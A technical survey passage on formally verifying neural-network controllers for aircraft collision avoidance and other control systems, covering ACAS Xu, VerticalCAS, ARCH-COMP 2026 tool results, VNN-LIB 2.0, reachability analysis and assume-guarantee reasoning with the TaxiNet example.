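Earlier researchers had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic maneuvers and noisy sensors. They estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but it was unclear whether the noise or the system itself was responsible. Bak and Tran ran 200 batches of 1.5 million simulations each without noise, 100 with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with their altitude difference shrinking. They drew the starting states evenly from the whole operating range.

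| | Same altitude | Changing altitude difference |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per batch of 1.5 million, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a near collision, 150 million simulations | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a near collision, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At equal altitude, one batch would have been enough to reveal that the system is unsafe. With a changing altitude difference, more than nine batches in ten would have found nothing, because a near collision also requires the countdown to reach zero at the right moment. The backward search had found an intruder that came too close at 390 feet per second, but in 150 million simulated runs at equal altitude, no intruder slower than 928 feet per second did. From the simulations alone, an engineer might have wrongly concluded that slower intruders are harmless.

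These rates do not estimate the risk in real airspace, where encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Developers of avoidance systems usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many realistic encounters. A system can reduce that number and still cause some near collisions, as with the intruder from behind.

### How far the results reach

The analysis assumes no sensor noise or pilot delay, so neither can explain a near collision it finds. Its ideal assumptions also limit the safety proof, which holds only while the intruder flies straight and the ownship obeys perfectly. The proof covers speeds of about 590 to 710 knots, which is faster than airliners cruise, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

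The proof also covers only the quantized system, and Bak and Tran state that the original system can be unsafe even if the quantized one is safe. Engineers could close this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft, so that they fly the system they proved safe, though this usually makes control slightly worse. A smaller gap is that the analysis checks for near collisions only once per second. Two fast aircraft approaching head-on can cover over 2,000 feet between checks, twice the width of the danger zone. Bak and Tran think known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

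The near collisions don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe, because the networks come from an early prototype. It is also unclear whether the compression caused the near collisions, because Bak and Tran did not run the original lookup table through the same encounters. The table might have failed in some of them too.

### Proofs for simpler systems

Julian and Kochenderfer had obtained more encouraging results three years earlier, with two open-source systems modeled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks and advises turns. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and advises the ownship on climbing and descending, with advisories ranging from "do not climb" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into cells, used a network verifier to find every advisory that could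 occur in each cell, and followed the cells forward in time until no new cells appeared.

They proved that HorizontalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart indefinitely, but only for one pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, and with exact turn rates. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. After they retrained the networks to alert more readily, it held with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety for equal speeds, or with position errors of up to 5%. The later findings on ACAS Xu are consistent with this. Bak and Tran proved the quantized version of the original, larger networks safe in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, but the near collisions appear once the speeds may vary.

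For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed an intruder in level flight and proved the system safe as long as the ownship's vertical acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. The proof failed at 6 feet per second squared. It also failed when they allowed the pilot three seconds to react, because the networks could respond to an ignored advisory by repeatedly reversing it. Adding a rule in ordinary code that forbids a second reversal restored safety without changing the networks. Because the cells overestimate what can happen, a failed proof does not show that a near collision is possible.

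*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead starts from a control envelope for vertical avoidance, which is a rule stating which advisories are safe in each state. An earlier team that included Platzer had already proved this rule in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical motion. Teuber and colleagues turned the rule into a query about a single pass of a network: does the network pick a permitted advisory in every state from which the rule can still guarantee safety? A permitted advisory leads to another such state, so a "yes" covers unlimited time, as in the example of the car in a crosswind.

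The query contains products and squares of variables, which ordinary network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclosed the curves between straight lines, passed the simplified queries to an existing verifier, and checked every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. They left out advisories of "clear of conflict". For intruders in level flight, they verified two of the nine networks, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. Six others failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses a previous advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and advises a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

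This result is compatible with the 2019 proof for VerticalCAS. Teuber and colleagues analyzed larger networks and checked every state from which safety is still possible. Julian and Kochenderfer checked only the states that an encounter can reach from its beginning, so their proof could hold even if a network gives terrible advice in states that its own earlier advice always avoids.

### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

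VerticalCAS is also a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyze controllers together with the physics of the systems they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with nine networks of 100 units each. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending toward it at one of four speeds. The countdown to the loss of horizontal separation starts at 25 seconds, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten one-second steps.

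A pilot can usually follow an advisory with several different accelerations. The tools used one of two fixed strategies instead of covering every combination. One strategy always uses the middle acceleration, and the other always uses the acceleration that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

| Initial sink rate | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
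| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

Three of the four participating tools attempted the benchmark, one of them only with the middle acceleration, and their results agree. No instance took longer than 0.4 seconds. The violations are not yet near collisions. The countdown stays at 15 seconds or more throughout the test, so the aircraft are still apart horizontally when they come too close in altitude.

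### Switching between networks

Bak and Tran's near collision at 964 feet per second involves ten of the 45 networks within 75 seconds. The advisory changes only twice, from "clear of conflict" to weak right and later to strong right. Each change comes in the same second that the countdown selects a different network. Verifying each network separately would not have covered the change from one to the next. The timing doesn't prove that switching caused the near collision, which barely qualifies as one, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when the countdown reaches zero.

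The rule that selects the network also needs checking. *Reluplex* lists 40 seconds as the sixth countdown value, while Bak and Tran list 50, and their trace switches networks at the points that fit 50. If 40 is correct, they ran the wrong network for ten seconds of this encounter. The near collisions at equal altitude do not depend on which value is correct, but part of the proof for fast aircraft does. A verifier that receives only a network and a set of inputs cannot detect this kind of mistake.

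Switching would be harmless if every network satisfied the same control envelope. Each permitted advisory would then lead to a state that the next network could handle, whichever one it was, and engineers could verify the networks one at a time. Teuber and colleagues found that the networks are far from meeting this condition. The network for "do not climb" passed, but as soon as it issues a different advisory, one of the six that failed may take over.

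Tools that follow the whole loop have to handle switching between networks directly, and support for this is still limited. According to Sasaki and colleagues, two of the tools that attempted VerticalCAS, CORA and JuliaReach, cannot handle several controllers by default, so their developers wrote special algorithms. The third, CROWN-Reach, proves at each step that only one advisory is possible, so it never has to follow two networks at once. That works when the starting altitudes differ by only 4 feet. With a larger set of starting states, some lead to one advisory and some to another, and the analysis has to follow each group into its own network.

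## Analysing several networks and the physics together

The most direct way to prove a property of a whole system is to analyse all its networks together, along with any equations of motion. A joint analysis can track how the parts depend on one another, which separate analyses cannot. But it also makes the calculation much larger, which has so far limited the approach to small systems.

### What separate bounds lose

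The functions f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, can stand in for a network and a slightly changed copy, where an engineer wants to know how much the outputs can differ. A tool that bounds each function separately finds that f lies between 0 and 2 and g between 0.1 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, f − g could be anywhere from −2.1 to 1.9. A better single-network verifier would not narrow this interval, because the two separate ranges are already exact. A tool that handles both functions together subtracts the formulas first, so x cancels and the difference is exactly −0.1.

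With ReLU units the cancellation is usually incomplete. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each function separately gives f − g ≤ 0.9. Linear bound propagation over both functions gives f − g ≤ 0.4, using the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and the lower line x/2 for the second. Splitting at x = 0 gives the true value of −0.1, but a tool that uses the fact that the two units are identical doesn't need to split.

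Comparisons like this come up whenever engineers retrain or compress a network and want to show that it still behaves like the old one. Verifying some properties of a single network also requires two copies of it. For example, "a closer obstacle never leads to weaker braking" compares the network's outputs for two different inputs.

### Queries over several networks

VNN-LIB, the language in which most verification tools receive their queries, used to support only one network with one input and one output. Engineers who wanted to verify a property involving two networks first had to merge their model files. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out that merging prevents tools from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, because the tools receive only one large network. They also point out that the resulting proof applies to the merged file, which is not one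 of the files that run in the deployed system.

The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contain several such workarounds. In one database application, a first network picks one of several second-stage networks to run. The old format could not represent this choice, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace them all. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the property relates the controller's output to its input, so the proposers added connections that copy the input to the output. In a power grid benchmark, the proposers built the sines and cosines of the electrical equations into the network.

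Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* announced the new version in December 2025. A query can now declare any number of networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside hidden layers. It can also state that two declarations use the same model file ("equal-to"), or files with the same structure but different weights ("isomorphic-to"). A tool can then transfer bounds from one to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they give no measurements.

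Suppose that engineers have retrained a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and want its first score to stay within 0.05 of the old network's. In words, the query would be:

1. Declare a network "old" with input A and output B.
2. Declare a network "new", isomorphic to "old", with input C and output D.
3. Assert that the five numbers in A lie in their permitted ranges and that each equals the corresponding number in C.
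4. Assert that the first number in B differs from the first number in D by more than 0.05.

If the tool returns "unsat", no permitted input makes the scores differ by more than 0.05. Without the equalities in line 3, the tool could compare the networks' scores for two different encounters.

A query can connect two networks by requiring the first network's output to equal the second one's input. It can also describe simple code between them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and case distinctions. It still can't express sine or cosine, so many equations of motion can't be written in it. The new version also requires authors to state which kind of numbers they mean. If they choose "real", they explicitly allow the tool to ignore rounding and accept that its answer may be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer.

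Tool support for the new format is still uneven. In VNN-COMP 2026, all regular benchmarks came in both the old and the new format, and tools could fall back on the old one for anything they didn't support. Four extended benchmarks, with 200 instances in total, existed only in the new format. PyRAT's developers say they added support for queries with several networks and inputs. CORA entered two of the four extended benchmarks, both based on the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are listed as entering all benchmarks, while SobolBox accepts only the old format. The organizers want to move entirely to the new format next year.

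A tool can conform to VNN-LIB 2.0 and still reject queries with several networks, as long as it declares this limitation. Conforming tools have a "supports" command that lists what they can handle, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists so that users can search for a suitable tool.

### Joint limits on several outputs

Checking the outputs of a single network one at a time can lose information in the same way. For example, a keypoint detector finds landmarks in an image, such as the nose and wingtips of a parked aircraft, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Suppose this software averages two landmarks and tolerates an error of 1 pixel in the average. Checking the landmarks separately means limiting each error to 1 pixel. A detector that is off by +1.5 pixels on one landmark and −1.5 on the other fails this check, although the errors cancel in the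 average.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify all keypoints against a joint limit instead. The user describes the acceptable combinations of errors by linear inequalities. The input set consists of an original image, several altered versions, and all weighted averages of these. The detector produces one heatmap per keypoint, and the brightest pixel in each gives the keypoint's position. The method has three steps:

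1. Compute a set that encloses every heatmap the network can produce from these images.
2. Search this set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels give an unacceptable combination of errors. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they are 0 or 1 and mark the brightest pixel.
3. If no such heatmaps exist, the detector is robust on the whole input set. If the search finds some, the result is "unknown", because the enclosing set also contains heatmaps that the network never produces.

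Luo and Liu report verifying a high proportion of images, and their method still works at strict error limits where separate checks fail. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the chosen images, and the errors are measured in pixels, so someone still has to work out what they mean for the aircraft's position.

### Putting the plant into the query

For a system that moves, the analysis also has to include the plant, the physical thing the network controls. One approach, as in the crosswind example, is to find a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step.

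Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, first tried to check this condition for controller and plant together. They could not put the plant into the constraints of a specialized network verifier's query, because such verifiers cannot handle arithmetic that mixes a network's input and output, such as "next position = position + 0.1 × command". They could not encode the plant as part of the network either, because the verifiers supported too few operations. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, accepted the whole formula but timed out after an hour on every network larger than 2 × 56 units. Zhou and Tripakis then split the condition at the controller's output, which let them check networks of up to 2 × 1,024 units in seconds.

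A benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team avoids mixing networks and equations by replacing the physics with another network. The team trained a small ReLU network to imitate the motion of a quadrotor drone in two dimensions. Alongside the controller, they trained a function V that works like a measure of energy and should fall as the drone settles. The query then contains only ReLU networks, but the proof is about the network that imitates the drone. Someone has to bound that network's error before the result can apply to a real drone.

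### Following the loop forward

Most tools for closed loops use forward reachability, which follows all possible states through time. The controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. For each interval, the tool does the following:

1. Enclose all current states in a set with a simple description, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, which gives a set containing every command it could issue.
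3. Solve the equations of motion for all these states and commands at once, and enclose every state the plant passes through until the next reading.
4. Compare this enclosure with the requirement. If it overlaps an unsafe region, the proof fails for now.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the interval as the new set of states and repeat.

If the loop reaches the end of the required time without an overlap in step 4, the system is safe for that long. An overlap may be a false alarm, so tools also simulate individual runs to look for real violations. CORA recomputes a violating run with guaranteed error bounds, since ordinary simulations have rounding errors.

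The cruise-control benchmark in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition is a simple case. One car is following another at a distance of 79 to 100 when the leading car brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the distance must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which is about 52 at the start. The network has five layers of 20 units and issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so each tool repeats the steps 50 times. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, the fastest in 0.12 seconds and the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

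### Why the enclosures grow

If a controller corrects half the error at every step, the next state is x + u, where the command u is −x/2. When x starts between −1 and 1, the error halves each time and is below 0.001 after ten steps. A tool that tracks the ranges of x and u separately takes u to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so it calculates that the next state is between −1.5 and 1.5. Its enclosure grows by half at every step and reaches ±57.7 after ten. This is the same problem as with f − g, except that each step now starts from the previous step's overestimate.

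Expressing u as a function of x solves the problem here, because x − x/2 is x/2. For a real network, a tool can only compute an approximation, such as u = −x/2 ± 0.05. This margin acts like the perception error in the lane-keeping example. Its effect stays bounded if the loop shrinks errors and grows without limit if the loop enlarges them.

The shape of the enclosure also matters. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, an upright box around it must be √2 times as wide. After ten such steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set is still the same size. Tools therefore use more flexible shapes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the plant's states by polynomials with an error margin.

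Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyze the pieces separately. In the example with two separate ranges, splitting the starting set into 100 pieces makes each piece 100 times narrower, but each still widens by half at every step. After about 11 steps, a piece is as wide as the whole set was at the start. Splitting therefore only postpones the problem, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of pieces. To verify a quadrotor in the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach needed 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces.

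Symbolic unrolling puts several steps into one optimization problem and computes a box only at the end. This preserves the dependence of later states on the first one, but each step enlarges the problem by adding another copy of the network and the plant. Tools often compute boxes step by step to get rough bounds, then tighten them with a symbolic calculation.

### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by computing the last few steps backward. The search for near collisions in ACAS Xu also ran backward, but unlike FABRIC, it relied on rounding the networks' inputs.

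To show that a system avoids an unsafe region, FABRIC computes a set that encloses every state from which the system might enter the region in the remaining steps. The system is safe if the forward enclosures never touch the unsafe region and the last one doesn't touch this backward set. To show that a system reaches its goal, FABRIC needs a set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal, and the last forward enclosure must lie entirely inside that set. The proofs remain valid if the set for the unsafe region is larger than necessary or the set for the goal is smaller than it could be.

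The algorithm computes the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states that could lead to the unsafe region. The first calculation covers the whole operating range, so the bounds are loose. The algorithm then repeats the calculation inside the box defined by these bounds, until the box hardly shrinks or ten rounds have passed. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude, it produced boxes over 2,900 times smaller in volume than those of an earlier tool, in less time.

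For the goal, the most successful version samples many states and keeps those from which the system certainly reaches the target. It uses these states only to choose a large box inside the region they span, then runs a forward analysis on the whole box to provide the proof.

The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controllers that Akinwande and colleagues tested. A forward analysis proves both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

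| System and controller | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe region | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight), 3 × 200 units | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model), 1,000 units | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control, 3 × 128 units | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FABRIC is clearly faster only on the unicycle, where 47 of the 50 steps ran forward and 3 backward. Akinwande and colleagues chose this split by hand and leave automating the choice to future work. The baseline they compared against was their own group's forward method. On ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark, which has the same starting states but a different goal, three tools verified the 500-unit controller in 7 to 11 seconds. FABRIC took 521 seconds in total for a controller of that size, so even its best result doesn't make it the fastest option.

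### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. The table shows the results of the three tools that attempted most of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. It leaves out VerticalCAS and two more TORA controllers, which all four tools verified.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 |
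| TORA, ReLU controller | Proved, 9.0 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 65.6 |
| Unicycle | Proved, 8.0 | Proved, 10.5 | Proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.6 | Proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | Undecided | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | Violated, 5.6 | Violated, 1.2 | Violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 | Violated, 6.1 | Violated, 1.9 |
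| Attitude control | Proved, 5.2 | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Smaller starting set only |
| Navigation, standard controller | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | Proved, 2.3 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Smaller starting set only |
| CartPole | Smaller starting set only | Not proved | No result |

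No tool is best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach but could neither prove nor disprove the specification for the double pendulum with looser limits. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after its developers narrowed the starting range by a factor of 100 in each of six variables.

How engineers train a controller can matter more than which tool they use to verify it. The two navigation controllers have the same design and both steer a robot around an obstacle, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in almost seven minutes.

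Nobody fully solved CartPole or spacecraft docking. In CartPole, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, issuing a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. The enclosure of reachable states can therefore grow at each of 500 steps. CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40% as wide as specified, which in four dimensions is about 2.6% of the specified volume.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty of verification on this nonlinear requirement, while CORA's developers report that their enclosure explodes over time even though simulated runs look stable. The small initial margin may be another reason. At the nearest corner of the starting region, the speed can already be 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate breaks the proof. JuliaReach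 succeeded when its developers halved the starting speeds, which leaves far more room below the limit.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, the controller for the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools proved it safe with a command every 0.05 seconds. The results don't contradict each other, because they concern different systems. A proof about a closed loop depends on its timing as well as on its network and its equations. (On attitude control, immrax's results table lists a violation, while the accompanying text says that the tool verified the benchmark.)

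The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. Closed loops still lack a common query language. The organizers distribute the equations as program code and the requirements as plain text, so each team has to translate them for its own tool and may make mistakes.

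### The size of these systems

The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The docking controller, with two layers of 256 units, has about 68,000 parameters. VGGNet16, which tools can verify in isolation for some small input sets, has 138 million, about 2,000 times as many. A benchmark network from Collins Aerospace takes 1.2 million inputs, a more realistic number for a system that works with camera images.

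The benchmark controllers receive the state of the plant directly, not images. In a car or aircraft, other networks would first have to estimate that state from sensor data. VerticalCAS is the only one of the 12 benchmarks with more than one network in its loop, and its networks run one at a time, so none feeds another. The competition therefore has no example of a camera network and a control network working together. The proofs also cover short periods, at most 40 seconds.

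## Contracts between components

The alternative to a joint analysis is to analyze each component separately and specify what it may rely on from the others and what it must deliver to them. A component's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, which must hold whenever the assumption does. Computer scientists have worked on proofs that use such contracts, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, for more than four decades.

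### The basic rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning uses triples ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also has the property P. If A is simply "true", M has to ensure P without any help. For a system of two components M₁ and M₂, the simplest rule is:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

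The sign ∥ means that the components run together. In the crosswind example, M₁ is the car with its sensor and the wind, M₂ is the steering network, A is the network's specification, and P is the property that the car stays on the road. The algebra about the car's next position proves ⟨A, M₁, P⟩, and a network verifier can prove ⟨true, M₂, A⟩. Daggitt and colleagues used a general-purpose theorem prover to carry out a proof for a system with a neural controller, to their knowledge the first of its kind.

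Engineers can prove the premise about M₁ before they train the network, and they don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain it. The premise about M₂ does not mention P. The hard part is finding A, which must be strong enough that M₁ is safe with any component that satisfies it, but weak enough that M₂ satisfies it.

### Cutting one network into parts

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), by Duong, Shriver and colleagues, describes CoVeNN, a tool that applies this rule inside a single network, where a verifier can prove both premises. They wanted to reduce the memory that verification needs. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle image classifiers of up to nine blocks of layers but ran out of memory on deeper ones.

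CoVeNN cuts the network between layers. The assumption at each cut is a box, which gives a range for every number that crosses the cut. In a small example, one input lies between −2 and 2, the other between −1 and 1, and two numbers cross the cut. The property to verify is that output y1 always exceeds output y2.

1. A verifier computes rough bounds for the front part and proves that the two numbers stay within ±5 and ±10. From such a large box, it cannot prove the property for the back part.
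2. CoVeNN looks for the most extreme values that the front part actually produces, and finds ±2 and ±4. Since this search may have missed some values, it guesses a box in between, ±3 and ±5.
3. The verifier fails to prove that the front part stays in this box, but the failed attempt yields bounds that it can prove, ±4 and ±7.
4. Starting from ±4 and ±7, the verifier proves that y1 exceeds y2. Both premises now hold for the same box, so the property holds for the whole network.

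If the last step fails, CoVeNN tries again with tighter boxes. It eventually answers "unsat" or "unknown" and never produces a counterexample.

Duong and colleagues tested it on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each.

| Tool | Proved, of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT, rough boxes only | 45 |
| CoVeNN using α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT | 95 |

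CoVeNN's advantage appears on networks too large for the other tools. On the smallest image classifier, it did not split the network and proved 11 of 20 properties, the same number as NeuralSAT alone. It split the largest, which has 110 layers and 706,000 parameters, into three parts and proved 13 of 20, while NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN, because it lacks full support for one type of layer in these benchmarks and its own developers would have tuned it more carefully.

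The cuts also lose information, because a box does not record how the numbers crossing the cut vary together. No tool produced an answer for 42 of the 140 properties.

### TaxiNet

CoVeNN works because both sides of the boundary are functions with known formulas. In most systems, one side is a camera, and no known formula describes how the world produces its images.

TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network from Boeing, uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller uses both estimates to steer, and the aircraft's movement determines the next picture. On a set of 11,108 images, the network's average errors were about 1.2 meters and 7.9 degrees, according to Corina Păsăreanu's 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

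In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) wanted to guarantee two properties from their industry partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the center line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

M₁ contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ contains the camera and the network. Both parts of M₁ are simple finite-state models. The coarsest version has three positions (left of center, middle and right of center), with limits at 2.7 meters, and three headings (left, straight and right), with limits at about 11.7 degrees. The controller turns each of the nine possible estimates into a command.

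| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of center | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Middle | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of center | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

With perfect estimates, this system never violates either property. Păsăreanu and colleagues then removed the camera and the network from the model and let the estimates be anything at all. Instead of guessing an assumption, they used an algorithm to compute one:

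1. Combine the controller and the motion with the safety properties, so that every violation leads to an error state.
2. Work backward from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state before the next estimate arrives, count that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the violation any more.
3. Choose which signals an observer can see, and merge the states that this observer cannot tell apart. If one of the merged states is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
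4. Add the sequences of signals that the controller and the aircraft never produce, and place no restriction on them.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The remaining state machine is the assumption.

If the observer sees both the true positions and the estimates, the result is the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on perception under which the rest of the system stays safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception component satisfies this assumption exactly when the whole system is safe, so it never rules out a network that would keep the system safe.

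### Wrong estimates that do no harm

The algorithm's output also yields requirements for single images. Suppose that the aircraft is right of center and heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the permitted angle, so the only safe command is to turn left. By the table above, three estimates lead to that command. The requirement is therefore:

If the aircraft is truly right of center and heading right, the estimate must be "middle, heading right", "right of center, heading straight" or "right of center, heading right".

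Two of these estimates are wrong. An aircraft 7.5 meters to the right of the center line may appear to the network to be 2.5 meters to the left, an error of 10 meters, and the system is still safe as long as the network sees that the aircraft is heading right. But a tiny error can be dangerous in the same model. If the aircraft is 3 meters to the right and heading 12 degrees to the right, an estimate of 2.6 meters and 11 degrees counts as "middle, heading straight". The controller then goes straight, which the model treats as leaving the taxiway. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what this controller needs. (The second case partly reflects the coarse grid, in which one command can move the aircraft sideways by a whole band.)

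More estimates are safe in the other situations. When the aircraft is in the middle and heading straight, all nine are safe for one step. Six are safe in four situations, and three are safe in the mirror image of the example. Engineers can test a network against these requirements using single labeled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the industry partner is using the requirements to work out what the network needs to do.

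### The size of the assumption

To test whether the algorithm can handle finer grids, Păsăreanu and colleagues increased the number of position bands, kept the three heading ranges, and ran the computation on a laptop. The assumptions in this table use only the estimates as signals.

| Position bands | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
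| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The network's size does not affect these times, because the network is not part of the calculation. The assumption grows in proportion to the number of bands and stays small enough to read or run on an aircraft. Computation time grows much faster, increasing by a factor of 28 when the number of bands rises from 51 to 101. A realistic aircraft model would also have more variables than position and heading.

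### The premise that nobody proved

For TaxiNet, the algorithm provides ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. The rule also requires ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, which means that the camera and the network must satisfy the assumption in all light and weather and on every taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove this and consider a proof infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose testing the network against the assumption or enforcing it with a runtime monitor, which detects during operation when a condition needed for safety is broken.

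A monitor on the aircraft has no access to the true position, so it has to use the assumption that is defined only over estimates. At the coarsest grid, this assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The aircraft starts in the middle, heading straight. If the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the monitor moves to the state "right of center, heading right", and it raises an alarm unless the next estimate leads to a left turn.

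In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, calculating each position from the last one and the command. This works because the model starts from a known position and gives each command exactly one outcome. If a real aircraft were this predictable, it could stay on the taxiway without a camera. With wind, slipping tires or an uncertain starting position, the same commands could lead to several positions, and the assumption would have to exclude every estimate that is unsafe in any of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption over estimates alone may not exist for some systems.

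They also examined how often the monitor would raise an alarm, using a table of how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. The monitored model never violated the two safety properties, but the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer. It rose much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates they published for one version imply an alarm within the first two estimates in about 8% of runs, within ten in about 49%, and within thirty in about 88%. In the model, each alarm stops a command that would have broken a safety property, so none of them is false, and the figures also show how often this aircraft would fail without a monitor.

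The safety argument therefore depends heavily on what the aircraft does after an alarm. In the model, an alarm leads to an abort state in which nothing further happens. In a talk, Păsăreanu calls this a "safe fail state" and acknowledges that blocking the system is safe but prevents it from operating. A real aircraft also keeps rolling after an alarm, and the model does not include braking distance. An aircraft that is 1 meter inside the limit and pointing 30 degrees outward crosses the limit after rolling 2 more meters. The guarantee depends on a fallback that works from every state in which the monitor can raise an alarm.

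### Several learned components

The basic rule extends to three or more components, and each boundary then needs its own assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), an early proposal, uses the example of a car that must stop within 3 seconds of a traffic light turning red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within 3 seconds if the network reports "red". The contract for the network is local robustness around known images. But most images of red lights lie outside the regions that a verifier can cover, and for those images the car again depends on a monitor.

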